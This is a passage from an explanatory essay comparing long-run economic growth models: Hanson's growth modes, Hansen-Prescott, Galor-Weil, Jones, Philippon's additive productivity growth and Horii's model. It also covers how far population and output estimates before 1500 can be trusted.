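A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of between 11 and 12% a year. The world economy has never come close to that, but Hanson's formula doesn't predict such growth yet, because the transition is only half complete in 2020. With his parameters, the formula predicts growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and almost 6% in 2026, and a 2.7-fold increase in GWP between 2000 and 2019.

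In Roodman's data, it doubled, growing 3.7% a year compared with 5.4% in the formula. The four-term sum is somewhat closer but also too high, at 2.4-fold. Growth has since slowed to about 3% a year, which has widened the gap.

Hanson ran his own test, fitting both versions to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict the twentieth century. GWP grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES version, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold. The CES version put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the later estimate. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

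Moving the transition date later again doesn't fully reconcile the 6.3-year doubling time with the data. With a transition in 2060 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives 2.2-fold growth between 2000 and 2019, which is close to the actual figure. But the growth rate should then rise from decade to decade as the new mode takes over. It hasn't risen since the 1960s, and so far there is no sign that it is heading towards 11%. The forecast of a doubling every two weeks is calculated from the 6.3-year figure, so it has the same problem. If industry's true doubling time is nearer 20 years, the same three factors give a next doubling time of about four to seven weeks.

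### What three transitions can show

The forecast depends on the similarity of the three speed-ups in the table, which are about 150, 250 and 140 times, but they are similar only in the CES version. In the sum of four exponentials, the speed-ups are about 150, 270, 15 and 4 times, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Both versions have the same number of free parameters, and the total squared error of the CES version is only 8.5% smaller, which is little reason to choose the version with the regular pattern.

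Even if one accepts the pattern, three cases are weak evidence about a fourth. If the speed-ups are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next one has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the first three, whatever the distribution. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks should therefore be wrong half the time. One of the three cases also compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human numbers, and Hanson notes that brain size doesn't translate directly into output.

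The good fit is also less impressive than it looks. We would expect Hanson's curves to fit better than a hyperbola, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. A participant in an online discussion of the researcher Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* added that even someone who thinks "three exponentials" as likely as a simpler theory has to divide that probability among many possible combinations of rates and dates, so any particular combination starts out less likely. In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Hanson never specified how the errors should behave. Without that, nobody can calculate how probable the data are under his model or compare it properly with a rival.

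The hunting mode has even less evidence behind it. Its constant rate depends on estimates for three dates, 2 million BCE, 750,000 BCE and 10,000 BCE, and the geneticists Hanson cites said only that they could not reject exponential growth over that time. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader wondered whether the people who compiled the world output figures had assumed exponential growth. Another complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it will die before anyone can check it.

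Hanson has kept his forecast of a new growth mode but changed the numbers. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected the new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2004, he expected it in about 70 years, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days, according to an essay of his that Finney (2004) passed on to a mailing list in *Robin Hanson*. In the essay, Hanson admits that the idea sounds "crazy", but says that forecasts of farming or industry would have sounded just as crazy beforehand. He also gives an example of a gradual transition, modelled on the one to industry, in which growth of 6% in 2040 might rise to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

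Finney found this hard to reconcile with another of Hanson's papers. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that growth depends on the supply of investment as well as on technology, and that people's impatience normally limits that supply. The world economy takes a long time to absorb even something as useful as the computer, so one new technology is unlikely to push it quickly into a much faster mode. Hanson's essay partly answers this. Most of the world's income pays for human labour, so machines that could do almost any job would remove the limit that slow population growth places on the economy. This argument is about one particular technology and doesn't depend on the pattern of past eras.

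### A single escape from stagnation

Many economists who model the Industrial Revolution also divide history into eras, but they need only two, a Malthusian past and modern growth. The transition happens once, and its cause is part of the model.

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain it with two ways of producing the same good. Farms use capital K, labour N and land L, while factories need only capital and labour. With the values that they chose, output is

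farms: A_F·K^0.1·N^0.6·L^0.3

factories: A_S·K^0.4·N^0.6

Farm productivity (A_F) rises by 3.2% per 35-year generation, and factory productivity (A_S) by 52%. At first, factory methods are so unproductive that nobody uses them. The economy is Malthusian during this period, so wages stay constant.

A business will open a factory once it can make the good for less than it sells for. If w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital, this happens when

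A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4·(w/0.6)^0.6.

In a Malthusian economy, w and r are constant, so the right-hand side stays fixed while the left-hand side keeps growing and eventually exceeds it. From then on, workers and capital move to factories. Because factories don't need land, a growing population no longer lowers wages, and income per person eventually grows by about 2% a year. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, farms go from employing everyone to using less than 1% of labour and capital within three generations, even though productivity in both methods grows at the same rate before and after the switch.

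The model fits several facts about England and America. English real wages were about the same in 1264 as in the late eighteenth century. They rose more than 50% above normal in the century after 1410, when the Black Death had left the population about a third below its trend. British output per hour rose 22-fold in the two centuries or so after 1780. The model also implies that land becomes less important, and the value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's national output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

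Hansen and Prescott prove that the switch is inevitable, but only by assuming that factory methods improve by about 1.2% a year even while nobody uses them. This assumption is hard to defend. It implies that factory methods were about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before the first factory opened than when it opened, and it is hard to say what productivity could mean for a way of working that didn't exist. As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, the modern economy is present from the start and grows unseen. Hansen and Prescott also took the link between income and population growth from historical data, so their model reproduces the fall in birth rates without explaining it.

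#### Schooling and smaller families

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) explains the move from one era to the next with a model in which the speed of technical progress changes how parents raise their children.

When farming methods stay the same for centuries, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling has little value. Schooling becomes more valuable when methods change quickly, because the parents' experience is soon out of date and educated children are better able to work out new methods for themselves. Parents therefore choose schooling only if technology improves faster than some threshold. Raising a child takes time, and educating one takes more, so parents who educate their children have fewer of them.

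The speed of progress depends on the number of people and on how educated they are. This gives three stages.

1. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile. The economy always returns to the same state, with no schooling and incomes near subsistence. Each increase in population speeds up invention slightly, but family life stays the same.
2. At a medium population, there are two stable states. If nobody is educated, progress stays slow and schooling remains pointless. If many people are educated, progress is fast and schooling pays. An economy that starts without schooling stays without it.
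3. Once the population is large enough, even uneducated people invent fast enough to push progress over the threshold. The state without schooling disappears. Parents begin to educate their children, who invent more, which makes schooling more valuable still.

Galor and Weil call the early state a "pseudo steady state" because it looks permanent for thousands of years and then disappears. Population growth, which Kremer treats as the cause of acceleration, continues smoothly throughout, and the break comes from how families respond to it.

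At first, higher incomes let families have more children and educate them better. Later, the value of schooling rises so much that families choose to have fewer children. European history followed this order. Population growth absorbed about two thirds of the growth in Western Europe's output between 1500 and 1820, but a fifth from 1929 to 1990. In England, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

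The large increase in English schooling came too late to have led to the first factories, though it can help explain why growth continued and birth rates fell. English people born between 1801 and 1805, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way, had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 for those born around 1900. Average schooling may be the wrong measure, however, if a small number of skilled mechanics and engineers mattered most.

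#### Was it inevitable?

In both of these models, an industrial revolution has to happen sooner or later. Jones, whose article came out in its final form in 2001, takes a more cautious position. In his model people choose how many children to have, and they produce ideas according to the same equation as before, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ. Better technology raises income per person, but more people on the same land reduce it. Growth in income can last only if the first effect is stronger, which means that

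λσ/(1 − φ) > 1 − β.

The left side is the percentage by which 1% more people eventually raise productivity through their ideas, where σ measures how much an idea adds to output. The right side, land's share in production, is the percentage by which 1% more people reduce income through crowding. If the inequality holds, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable. Otherwise, the loss from crowding outweighs the gain from ideas, and incomes can't keep growing.

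The date of the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on chance and institutions. Jones adds a variable for the share of output that goes to inventors, through patents, prizes or patrons, and interprets it as a measure of property rights. In his simulation, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. He breaks this down into a factor of 108 from having more people, a factor of 4 from building on earlier ideas, and a factor of 245 from better rewards for inventors. Without the simulation's large improvement in rewards in the twentieth century, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

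The factor of 245 may reflect more than institutions. Jones had no direct record of what inventors earned in 25,000 BCE, so he chose changes in property rights that made the simulated population match the historical one. The variable therefore includes the effect of anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing, science or schooling. His results do show that population growth and existing ideas fall far short of explaining modern growth in a model like this one, but they are much weaker evidence about which of the other causes explain the rest.

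### Whether to expect another jump

The two versions differ most about the future. If Hanson is right that modes follow a regular pattern, another jump is likely, and it may not be the last. Roodman notes that Hanson's reasoning, carried further, leads to a singularity. Suppose each new mode is 150 times as fast as the last and lasts for nine doublings. A mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks would be over in about five months, the next in about a day, and the one after that in less than ten minutes. Because the lengths of these eras add up to a finite time, the economy would become infinitely large by a definite date, even though growth within each era is only exponential. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process within a few decades at most.

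If history contains only one escape from stagnation, there is no series of accelerations to extrapolate. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth becomes steady after the economy stops depending on land, a transition that can happen only once. In Galor and Weil's, the transition ends with educated families and moderate population growth. Jones's model is the least encouraging, because the long-run growth rate of income per person is proportional to that of population, so if the population stops growing, incomes eventually do too. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition explains the record at least as well as continuous acceleration does, and he sees little in the past that points to another growth explosion. Roodman, in his comments on Garfinkel, gives significant weight to the possibility that growth will not accelerate again.

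None of these models rules out a further jump, however, because each includes only the technologies that its builders put in. One could add to Hansen and Prescott's model a third production method that needs no labour, just as its factories need no land. Under the same adoption rule, the new method would have no effect on output, wages or growth until it became cheap enough to use, so steady growth beforehand would not be evidence against its arrival. Cold Takes accepts that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess. It argues that the world's growth rate could change drastically again because it has done so before, whether the earlier changes were smooth or sudden.

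This also limits what we can learn about the cause of a break from its date. A total can start growing faster because a small part of it has been growing fast for a long time, because the cost of a new method has finally fallen below the price of its product, or because the number of inventors has passed a threshold. In all three cases, the cause began long before the growth rate changed.

Looking for the fast-growing part itself may be more useful. Hanson found a candidate for the industrial era in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. In 1750 world output took around a century to double, but it eventually reached the journals' pace. Hanson warns, however, that many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down as they become limited by its size.

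## The view that productivity grows in equal yearly steps, with rare jumps

In Hanson's model, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate within each era. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about the same absolute amount every year, which is slower than constant percentage growth and means a scale exponent B of −1 rather than 0. In his account, the yearly amount jumps once every century or two, so the long-run path is what the blog The Roots of Progress calls "piecewise linear", a series of straight lines of different steepness.

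Gross world product (GWP), which Roodman and Hanson studied, grows with the number of people and machines as well as with total factor productivity (TFP), so it can accelerate even while TFP rises by the same amount each year.

### A forecast from 1983

Philippon sets US TFP in 1947 at 1. Since then, TFP has risen by about 0.0245 a year. The growth rate was 2.45% at the start, but it had halved by the late 1980s, when TFP had doubled. Economists call this decline the productivity slowdown and have long found it puzzling. If growth is linear, the decline needs no further explanation, because equal steps are a shrinking percentage of a rising level.

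A straight line and an exponential curve fit total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. Philippon therefore fitted both to those years alone and used them to forecast TFP from 1984 to 2019. The line stayed close to actual TFP, and the curve rose far above it.

Yearly steps of 0.0245 and constant growth of about 1.8% a year both bring TFP to 1.88 in 1983. By 2019, TFP reaches 2.76 with the steps and 3.54 with constant growth. Philippon got nearly the same result from a separate data series for American businesses, with a step of 0.0276.

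It takes at least a decade to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. After t years of growth that starts at rate g, the exponential path is above the linear one by roughly (gt)²/2. If measurement errors are typically 1% and the gap needs to be twice that size, then (gt)²/2 = 0.02, so gt = 0.2, which takes ten years at 2% growth. In practice it takes longer, because forecasters have to estimate the trend from noisy data.

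In *Additive Growth*, a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) checks whether luck could explain the result. He simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which TFP grew exponentially, by 1.36% a year on average. A linear forecasting rule did slightly better than an exponential one in about a quarter of them. But its advantage was as large as in the actual US data in only 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down. Exponential growth at one fixed rate is therefore unlikely to have produced the US result by luck, but the simulation doesn't rule out exponential growth whose rate dropped at some point, for example in the 1970s.

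### Twenty-three countries

Philippon also used TFP estimates for 23 countries, most of them rich, from 1890 to 2019. For each year he made a linear and an exponential forecast of TFP ten years later, based on the recent trend. The linear forecasts were more accurate in every country, and the average error of the exponential ones was 30% to 60% larger. Taiwan is not among the 23, but its TFP also grew in a nearly straight line, rising fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in what economists often call a growth miracle.

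These results are better evidence that growth rates fell than that the steps were equal. Starting at 1.5% a year, TFP rises by 15% over ten years on a linear path and by 16% on an exponential one. That difference is too small to explain most of the gap in accuracy. The exponential forecasts did worse mainly because they extended past growth rates, and growth then slowed. Ordinary growth theory also predicts a falling rate in countries that were catching up with the leaders.

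The steps were far from equal in some places. The table shows the average yearly rise in TFP as a percentage of the US level in 1947.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Philippon concludes that the euro area and Japan have had a real slowdown, while the United States, Denmark and Sweden have not. He considers this an advantage of measuring against linear growth, because every country has slowed down when measured against exponential growth. But it also means that a single constant yearly step doesn't describe productivity growth since the war in Japan or the euro area.

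### A test that starts out favouring exponential growth

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare the two models more formally. (The first author is Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve, not the Charles Jones who modelled inventors' rewards.) The additive model's yearly step and the exponential model's growth rate can both drift over time. For each year, both models give a probability distribution for US TFP ten years later. A model gains credibility if it gave a high probability to the actual outcome.

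Jones and colleagues initially give the exponential model a 90% probability. The evidence up to 1960 hardly changes this, because TFP grew so slowly before the First World War that the two models' paths looked alike, and neither model predicted the jump in the 1930s. Robert Solow's pioneering measurement of TFP in 1957 used data for 1909 to 1949, which could not have settled the question. From the 1970s the additive model is more probable than the exponential one, and by 2022 its probability is close to 100%.

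The result also holds when the exponential model is allowed two changes in growth rate and the additive model only one change in step size. This largely answers the objection that growth was exponential but its rate dropped after the war. A simpler comparison of ten-year forecasts, which ignores the probabilities, also favors the additive model, with an average squared error of 0.068 compared with 0.158 for the exponential model.

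Jones and colleagues then took productivity forecasts from a long-running survey of professional forecasters and from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and converted them into forecasts of TFP. Most fit the additive model much better than the exponential one, except for some optimistic forecasts from the Council for 2017 to 2021. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than the professionals did, especially between 2010 and 2020. The forecasts are weak evidence about how the economy works, however, because forecasters who believe in exponential growth but lower their estimate after each disappointing year will produce much the same numbers.

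Jones and colleagues conclude that linear growth is a useful approximation. They say they can reject the strong upward curve of exponential growth, but not a weaker one, so B could be somewhere between −1 and 0. The evidence for China is inconclusive because growth there took off around 1980. The additive model also does worse in one of the 23 countries, which is Ireland in the text and Greece in the table of errors. In a later version, Jones and colleagues base the main claim on the United States alone and describe TFP growth there as "conditionally additive".

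### Why output per worker still curves upward

Linear TFP doesn't mean that incomes grow linearly, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. Let output be Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is TFP, K is capital and L is hours worked. The exponent α is capital's share in production, about 0.3. Businesses add capital until another machine earns just enough to cover its cost. If that cost stays the same, capital per hour rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Output per hour is A times capital per hour to the power α, which gives

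output per hour ∝ A^(1/(1−α)) = A^1.43.

As TFP rises in equal steps from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, output per hour rises from 1 to 2.7, 4.8 and 7.2. The gains are 1.7, 2.1 and 2.4, each larger than the last but smaller as a percentage increase. In the growth equation, B is −0.7 for output per hour, so its growth is between linear and exponential. Incomes can grow without limit while their growth rate falls towards zero.

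This helps explain why income per person can look exponential. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, fits a curve with constant growth of about 1.6% a year to US income per person from 1830 to 2018, and it stays close to the actual figures. But Philippon finds that a quadratic curve, whose growth rate falls in the long run, fits the period since 1890 slightly better. By the end of that period, the exponential curve is off by about $8,000 per person, or 13%.

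The choice of curve matters more for the future. Starting from the TFP trend in 2020 and holding population constant, Philippon forecasts that US output will double by 2060 if TFP grows exponentially and rise by 59% if it grows linearly.

### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

US TFP rose by 1.7% of its 1890 level each year between 1890 and 1933. At that pace it would have been zero in 1831, so the yearly steps must once have been smaller. Philippon looks for the dates when the step size changed, using data from the United States for the twentieth century and from Britain for earlier centuries, when Britain was the technological leader.

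Philippon finds only one break in the American data since 1890, around 1930. A statistical test puts it in 1933, but it could have come at any time between the late 1920s and the Second World War. Productivity could take off during the Great Depression, when millions were out of work, because TFP measures output relative to only the labour and capital in use. He attributes the break to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which were decades old but which businesses adopted on a large scale only then. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because they change how people work in most parts of the economy.

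Philippon has no direct measure of TFP before 1890, so he infers it from British income per person, using the relation between TFP and output per hour. With a capital share of one third, TFP is proportional to income per person raised to the power of two thirds. This assumes that people always worked the same number of hours and that capital's share never changed, which he calls "heroic assumptions". On this measure, British TFP was flat until about 1650, then rose in small equal steps until 1830 and in larger ones until the First World War.

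The break in 1650 is the most doubtful. In the following century, families in the English countryside took up spinning, weaving and other paid work at home, and more people probably had jobs. That would have raised income per person even if technology had not improved, and this would appear in the proxy as higher TFP. But Philippon notes that separate research on English productivity supports an early start.

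The size of the jump in 1930 depends on how one joins the British and American data. Within the United States, the yearly step rose from 1.7% to 5.7% of the 1890 level, a little more than threefold. In the revised version, Philippon uses British data until 1930 and American data afterwards, and the step rises about ninefold. Part of that increase comes from changing countries, because American steps were already larger than British ones before 1930.

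### How equal steps can add up to acceleration

Philippon combines the steps and the breaks in one rule. In an ordinary year, TFP rises by the current step, b. With a small probability p, a new general-purpose technology replaces the old step with a new one equal to a fraction ξ of the level that TFP has reached:

next year's step = b, with probability 1 − p

next year's step = ξ·A, with probability p.

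If p is 0, growth is linear forever. If p is 1 and ξ stays the same, every step is a fixed percentage of the current level, so growth is exponential. Philippon estimates that p is between 0.5% and 1% a year, or one break every 100 to 200 years on average.

In the 2022 version, ξ is 0.35% for 1650, 0.82% for 1830 and 3.26% for 1930. The other columns below follow from those steps.

| Era | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end | Average growth rate | TFP multiplied by |
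|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.35% | 0.21% | 0.27% | 1.6 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.82% | 0.45% | 0.60% | 1.8 |
| 1930–2019 | 3.26% | 0.84% | 1.5% | 3.9 |

The growth rate falls within every era, but its average is higher in each era than in the one before. The same rule therefore fits both the slowdown since the 1940s and the acceleration since the seventeenth century.

Growth accelerates across eras only if ξ keeps rising, as it did in 1830 and 1930. If a break came every 100 years and ξ were always 2%, TFP would triple in each era, growing by an average of 1.1% a year. Over many eras, that is ordinary exponential growth. The rule doesn't explain why ξ rose, or guarantee that a new step will be larger than the old one.

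Three breaks are also too few to estimate p well. If breaks occur at random, three in the roughly 420 years since 1600 are consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every 50 years to one every 700. Even with Philippon's narrower range, the chance of another break within the next 30 years is between 14% and 26%.

The breaks are also dated with hindsight, and several straight lines can fit almost any smooth curve, including one that accelerates continuously, if one is free to choose where the lines meet. Forecasts are a better test, but growth between 1600 and 1914 was so slow that the linear and exponential models forecast about equally well in many countries. The older breaks show that growth sped up but not that it was linear between them, so the good evidence for equal steps comes almost entirely from the era that began around 1930.

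Breaks are also hard to recognise when they happen. Philippon estimates that a statistician in 1830 would not have noticed the new trend until about 1850. A break in the 2020s might not be clear in the data until the 2040s, unless it was much larger. How long a technology's effect lasts is equally uncertain. Philippon speculates that growth was weak in the late 1970s because the effect of electricity was fading, and that computers later brought the recovery. If so, the steps after 1930 look equal only because one technology took over from another.

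### Whether ideas add or multiply

The equation for ideas, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ, gives equal steps when research effort R is constant and φ is zero. Philippon writes that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it."

Philippon argues that the microscope, an example of the kind people often use to defend exponential growth, shows only a short chain from better microscopes to new drugs to better health. For exponential growth, the new drugs would have to help build better microscopes, and so on without end. Computer chips come closer, because engineers use computers to design them. In services, he thinks such a loop is "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution".

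Philippon also asks what would have happened if the jump of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. If new ideas multiply productivity, every later improvement builds on the early gain, so US TFP would now be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high. If they add to it, TFP would be about 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. He finds the larger figures wildly implausible, but this is an intuition that someone who thinks electricity made many later inventions possible may not share.

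The growth of research is a more serious problem for the additive view. There are far more researchers than there were in the 1930s, and if φ were zero, the yearly steps should have grown with them. Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole, but equal steps imply this only if research effort hasn't changed. If research effort and TFP both double while the step stays the same, φ must equal −λ, meaning new ideas have become harder to find. Philippon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved this puzzle, but point out that formal research spending covers only part of innovation and that records from before the Second World War are mostly missing.

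One possible solution, which Philippon takes from Charles Jones, treats research as a search for the best recipe. In this model, researchers try recipes at random, and only the best one found so far matters. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, so that very good recipes are rare, the best of N recipes has an expected quality of about ln N plus a constant. Going from 1,000 recipes to 2,000 raises the expected quality of the best one by about 0.69, and so does going from a million to two million. If the number of recipes tried doubles every twenty years, technology improves by the same amount every twenty years.

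This model reconciles growing research with equal steps, but the steps stay equal only as long as research keeps growing exponentially. If the number of researchers levelled off, the steps would shrink.

### What TFP measures

All of this assumes that TFP is a reasonable measure of technology. Alexey Guzey and colleagues, whose work Philippon cites, argue that nobody should use it to measure innovation. Because TFP is a remainder, it also picks up errors in the data. US TFP fell by about 1% in some post-war years, although the country is very unlikely to have lost 1% of its technology. Irish TFP is also unreliable because Ireland's output figures differ greatly from its national income.

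The measure of US TFP that Philippon finds rising in equal steps counts labor only in hours worked, so it treats a better-educated workforce as better technology. When he removes the effect of education, the steps become smaller and seem to shrink over time, although that shrinkage is not statistically significant. Part of the rise also came from using talent better. Philippon cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the growth in US output per worker since 1960 came from opening skilled jobs to women and Black men. A country can do this only once, so the steps could be smaller over the next few decades even if inventors are just as productive.

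Whether growth follows a straight line also depends on how technology is measured. Economists can measure it by how much it raises output from given inputs, as Philippon does, or by how many extra workers it is equivalent to. The second measure is the first raised to the power 1.43, so they can't both follow a straight line. Philippon finds that US data fit a straight line about equally well using the first measure with education included or the second with education removed. He prefers the first version partly because it is easier to apply to other countries. The fall in growth rates is better supported than the straight line because it appears in both measures.

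### Steady growth from a constant flow of new goods

Ryo Horii, an economist at Osaka University, also assumes that past ideas don't make new ones easier to find, but reaches a different conclusion. In Horii's model, inventors introduce the same number of new products every year, and nothing in the economy grows exponentially. Even so, official statistics would show gross domestic product (GDP) growing at a constant percentage rate.

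The reason is that statisticians calculate growth by comparing the quantities of goods in neighbouring years at the same prices, then chaining the yearly growth rates together. A product therefore counts according to how much people spend on it. In Horii's model, each product improves quickly when it is new and more slowly as it ages, while buyers gradually move their spending to newer products. If a third of spending always goes to products that improve by 4% a year and the rest to products that improve by 1%, growth is always 2%, even though the products in each group change.

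Horii derives the growth rate for a simple version of the model:

g = β·(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε).

Here β is the yearly rate at which a brand-new product improves. The exponent ψ describes how much past improvements to a product help with further ones, and ε describes how readily buyers switch to cheaper products. With β = 5%, ψ = 0.7 and ε = 0.5, the economy grows by 2% a year. A single product improves by 5% a year at first, by 2% a year after a century, and eventually hardly at all.

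The formula works only if ε is smaller than ψ. Otherwise people keep spending too much on old products as they get cheaper, new products get a shrinking share of spending, and growth slows to zero. Horii shows that this condition is easier to meet if people also lose interest in old products.

The number of new products per year doesn't appear in the formula. If inventors introduced twice as many, consumers' well-being would improve twice as fast in this model, but measured growth would stay the same. GDP growth can therefore be a poor guide to both innovation and welfare, and a constant growth rate doesn't prove that ideas multiply.

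Horii did not fit the model to data, and the evidence is mixed. US income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1830, as Horii's model predicts, but TFP growth has fallen since the 1940s, as Philippon's model predicts. Horii's main objection to Philippon is that, over the very long run, equal steps make the growth rate fall towards zero unless new technologies keep raising the step, each time in proportion to the level of productivity already reached. The exponential growth that Philippon rejects for ordinary years then has to come from the breaks.

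## How far population and output figures before 1500 can be trusted

The evidence for equal yearly steps comes mostly from the last hundred years, when governments collected statistics. The other two accounts depend on much older figures. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Open Philanthropy notes in presenting Roodman's model, but most of the world had none, and nobody measured output. According to Asterisk, systematic estimates of national income began in the seventeenth century at the earliest.

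### One atlas behind most of the series

Most long-run population series derive from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer took most of his figures from it, but used Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE and United Nations data from 1920 on. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that several other series also drew on the atlas. The economist Angus Maddison, known for his estimates of past incomes, relied on it heavily for years before 1500. HYDE, a Dutch database of environmental history, was nearly identical to the atlas in the version Newberry examined, apart from UN data for recent decades and some regional estimates that Newberry couldn't trace.

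McEvedy and Jones relied in turn on older work, especially a set of estimates from 1948. For the time before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the population density of present-day gorillas. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made up numbers without evidence.

The compilers who worked independently of the atlas had no better evidence. Colin Clark published world population estimates in 1967, and the demographer John Durand later graded them from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data for that time and place. Except for China, no figure for a date before 1750 got better than a C. Jean-Noël Biraben wrote in 1980 that he had collected published figures for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past.

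The various series mostly agree, but De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, warned that this agreement doesn't show they are correct. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries, and says the same of many later ones. Researchers who use the atlas also miss whatever historians have learned since it was published in 1978.

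Combining population estimates from different sources can also change the calculated growth rate. Kremer's table has 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE, from Deevey, and 4 million in 10,000 BCE, from the atlas, which implies growth of 0.0012% a year. To avoid mixing sources, Kremer used Deevey's estimates for both dates, which gives 0.003%, more than twice as much.

### How De Long inferred output from population

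De Long's series, which Hanson used, multiplies Kremer's population by an estimate of income per person. Maddison had estimated incomes back to 1820. De Long noticed that between then and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher, with each extra percentage point of growth going with an extra $1,165 of income per person. If people have more surviving children when they are further above subsistence, he reasoned, the relationship should also work in reverse. He therefore calculated earlier incomes from population growth. In centuries when the population didn't grow, his incomes are about $360, so the rule is roughly

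income per person = $360 + $1,165 × (population growth in % a year).

In the resulting series, income falls from $494 in the year 1000 to $331 in 1300 and recovers to $512 by 1500. The slump comes from Kremer's population figures, which stop growing in the thirteenth century, not from observed incomes.

This makes the series circular as a test of whether larger economies grow faster. If two centuries each began with 200 million people, and population stayed constant in one but grew by 0.1% a year in the other, the rule would give incomes per person of $360 and about $477. Gross world product (GWP) would then be $72 billion and $95 billion. The faster-growing economy appears a third larger only because De Long used population growth to calculate income. The distortion is small over the whole period, since his estimates of income per person before 1500 stay between $331 and $530 while population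 rises about a hundredfold. It matters more in comparisons between neighbouring centuries.

De Long also had to decide how much new kinds of goods are worth. His preferred series adds a fourfold gain since 1800 for goods that didn't exist then, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. Between 1800 and 1850, GWP grew by 1.4% a year with this adjustment and 0.75% without it. When he republished the paper through Equitable Growth in 2014, he wrote that it was time to update it.

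Maddison's income estimates for years before 1820 are also partly assumptions. For Western Europe, he assumed growth of 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1820. According to the economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, later research puts European income in 1500 above $1,000 per person, compared with Maddison's $771. If the estimate for 1800 stays the same, the higher figure for 1500 lowers growth between those years by almost 0.09 percentage points a year and moves part of the rise into the Middle Ages. Our World in Data still uses growth rates from the Maddison database to extend its world GDP series to years before 1820.

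The circularity in the population figures is harder to correct. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from their view of its economy, and other compilers filled gaps by assuming a growth rate. A theory of growth rates may therefore fit these figures only because it matches the compilers' assumptions.

### What an error in the year 1 does

Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table below changes only the figure for the year 1.

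| People in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million (half) | 0.031% | 0.107% |
| 113 million (÷ 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (× 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 340 million (double) | 0.044% | 0.015% |

With Kremer's population figure for the year 1, growth speeds up by about 60% after that date. If the true population was 231 million, which is 36% above his figure, growth didn't speed up at all, and if it was higher still, growth slowed down. Changing the figure barely affects the growth rate before the year 1, because the error is spread over 10,000 years, but the later rate varies sevenfold.

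Errors of this size are quite possible. Modern estimates of Australia's Aboriginal population in 1788 range from 300,000 to 1.5 million, even though Europeans were there to observe it. Rounding can also matter when the numbers are small. Kremer puts world population at 5 million in 5000 BCE and 7 million in 4000 BCE. If both figures are correct to the nearest million, growth over that millennium could have been anywhere from 0.017% to 0.051% a year.

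### Garfinkel's case against the hyperbola

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel examined the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of Kremer's 37 intervals begin in those years.

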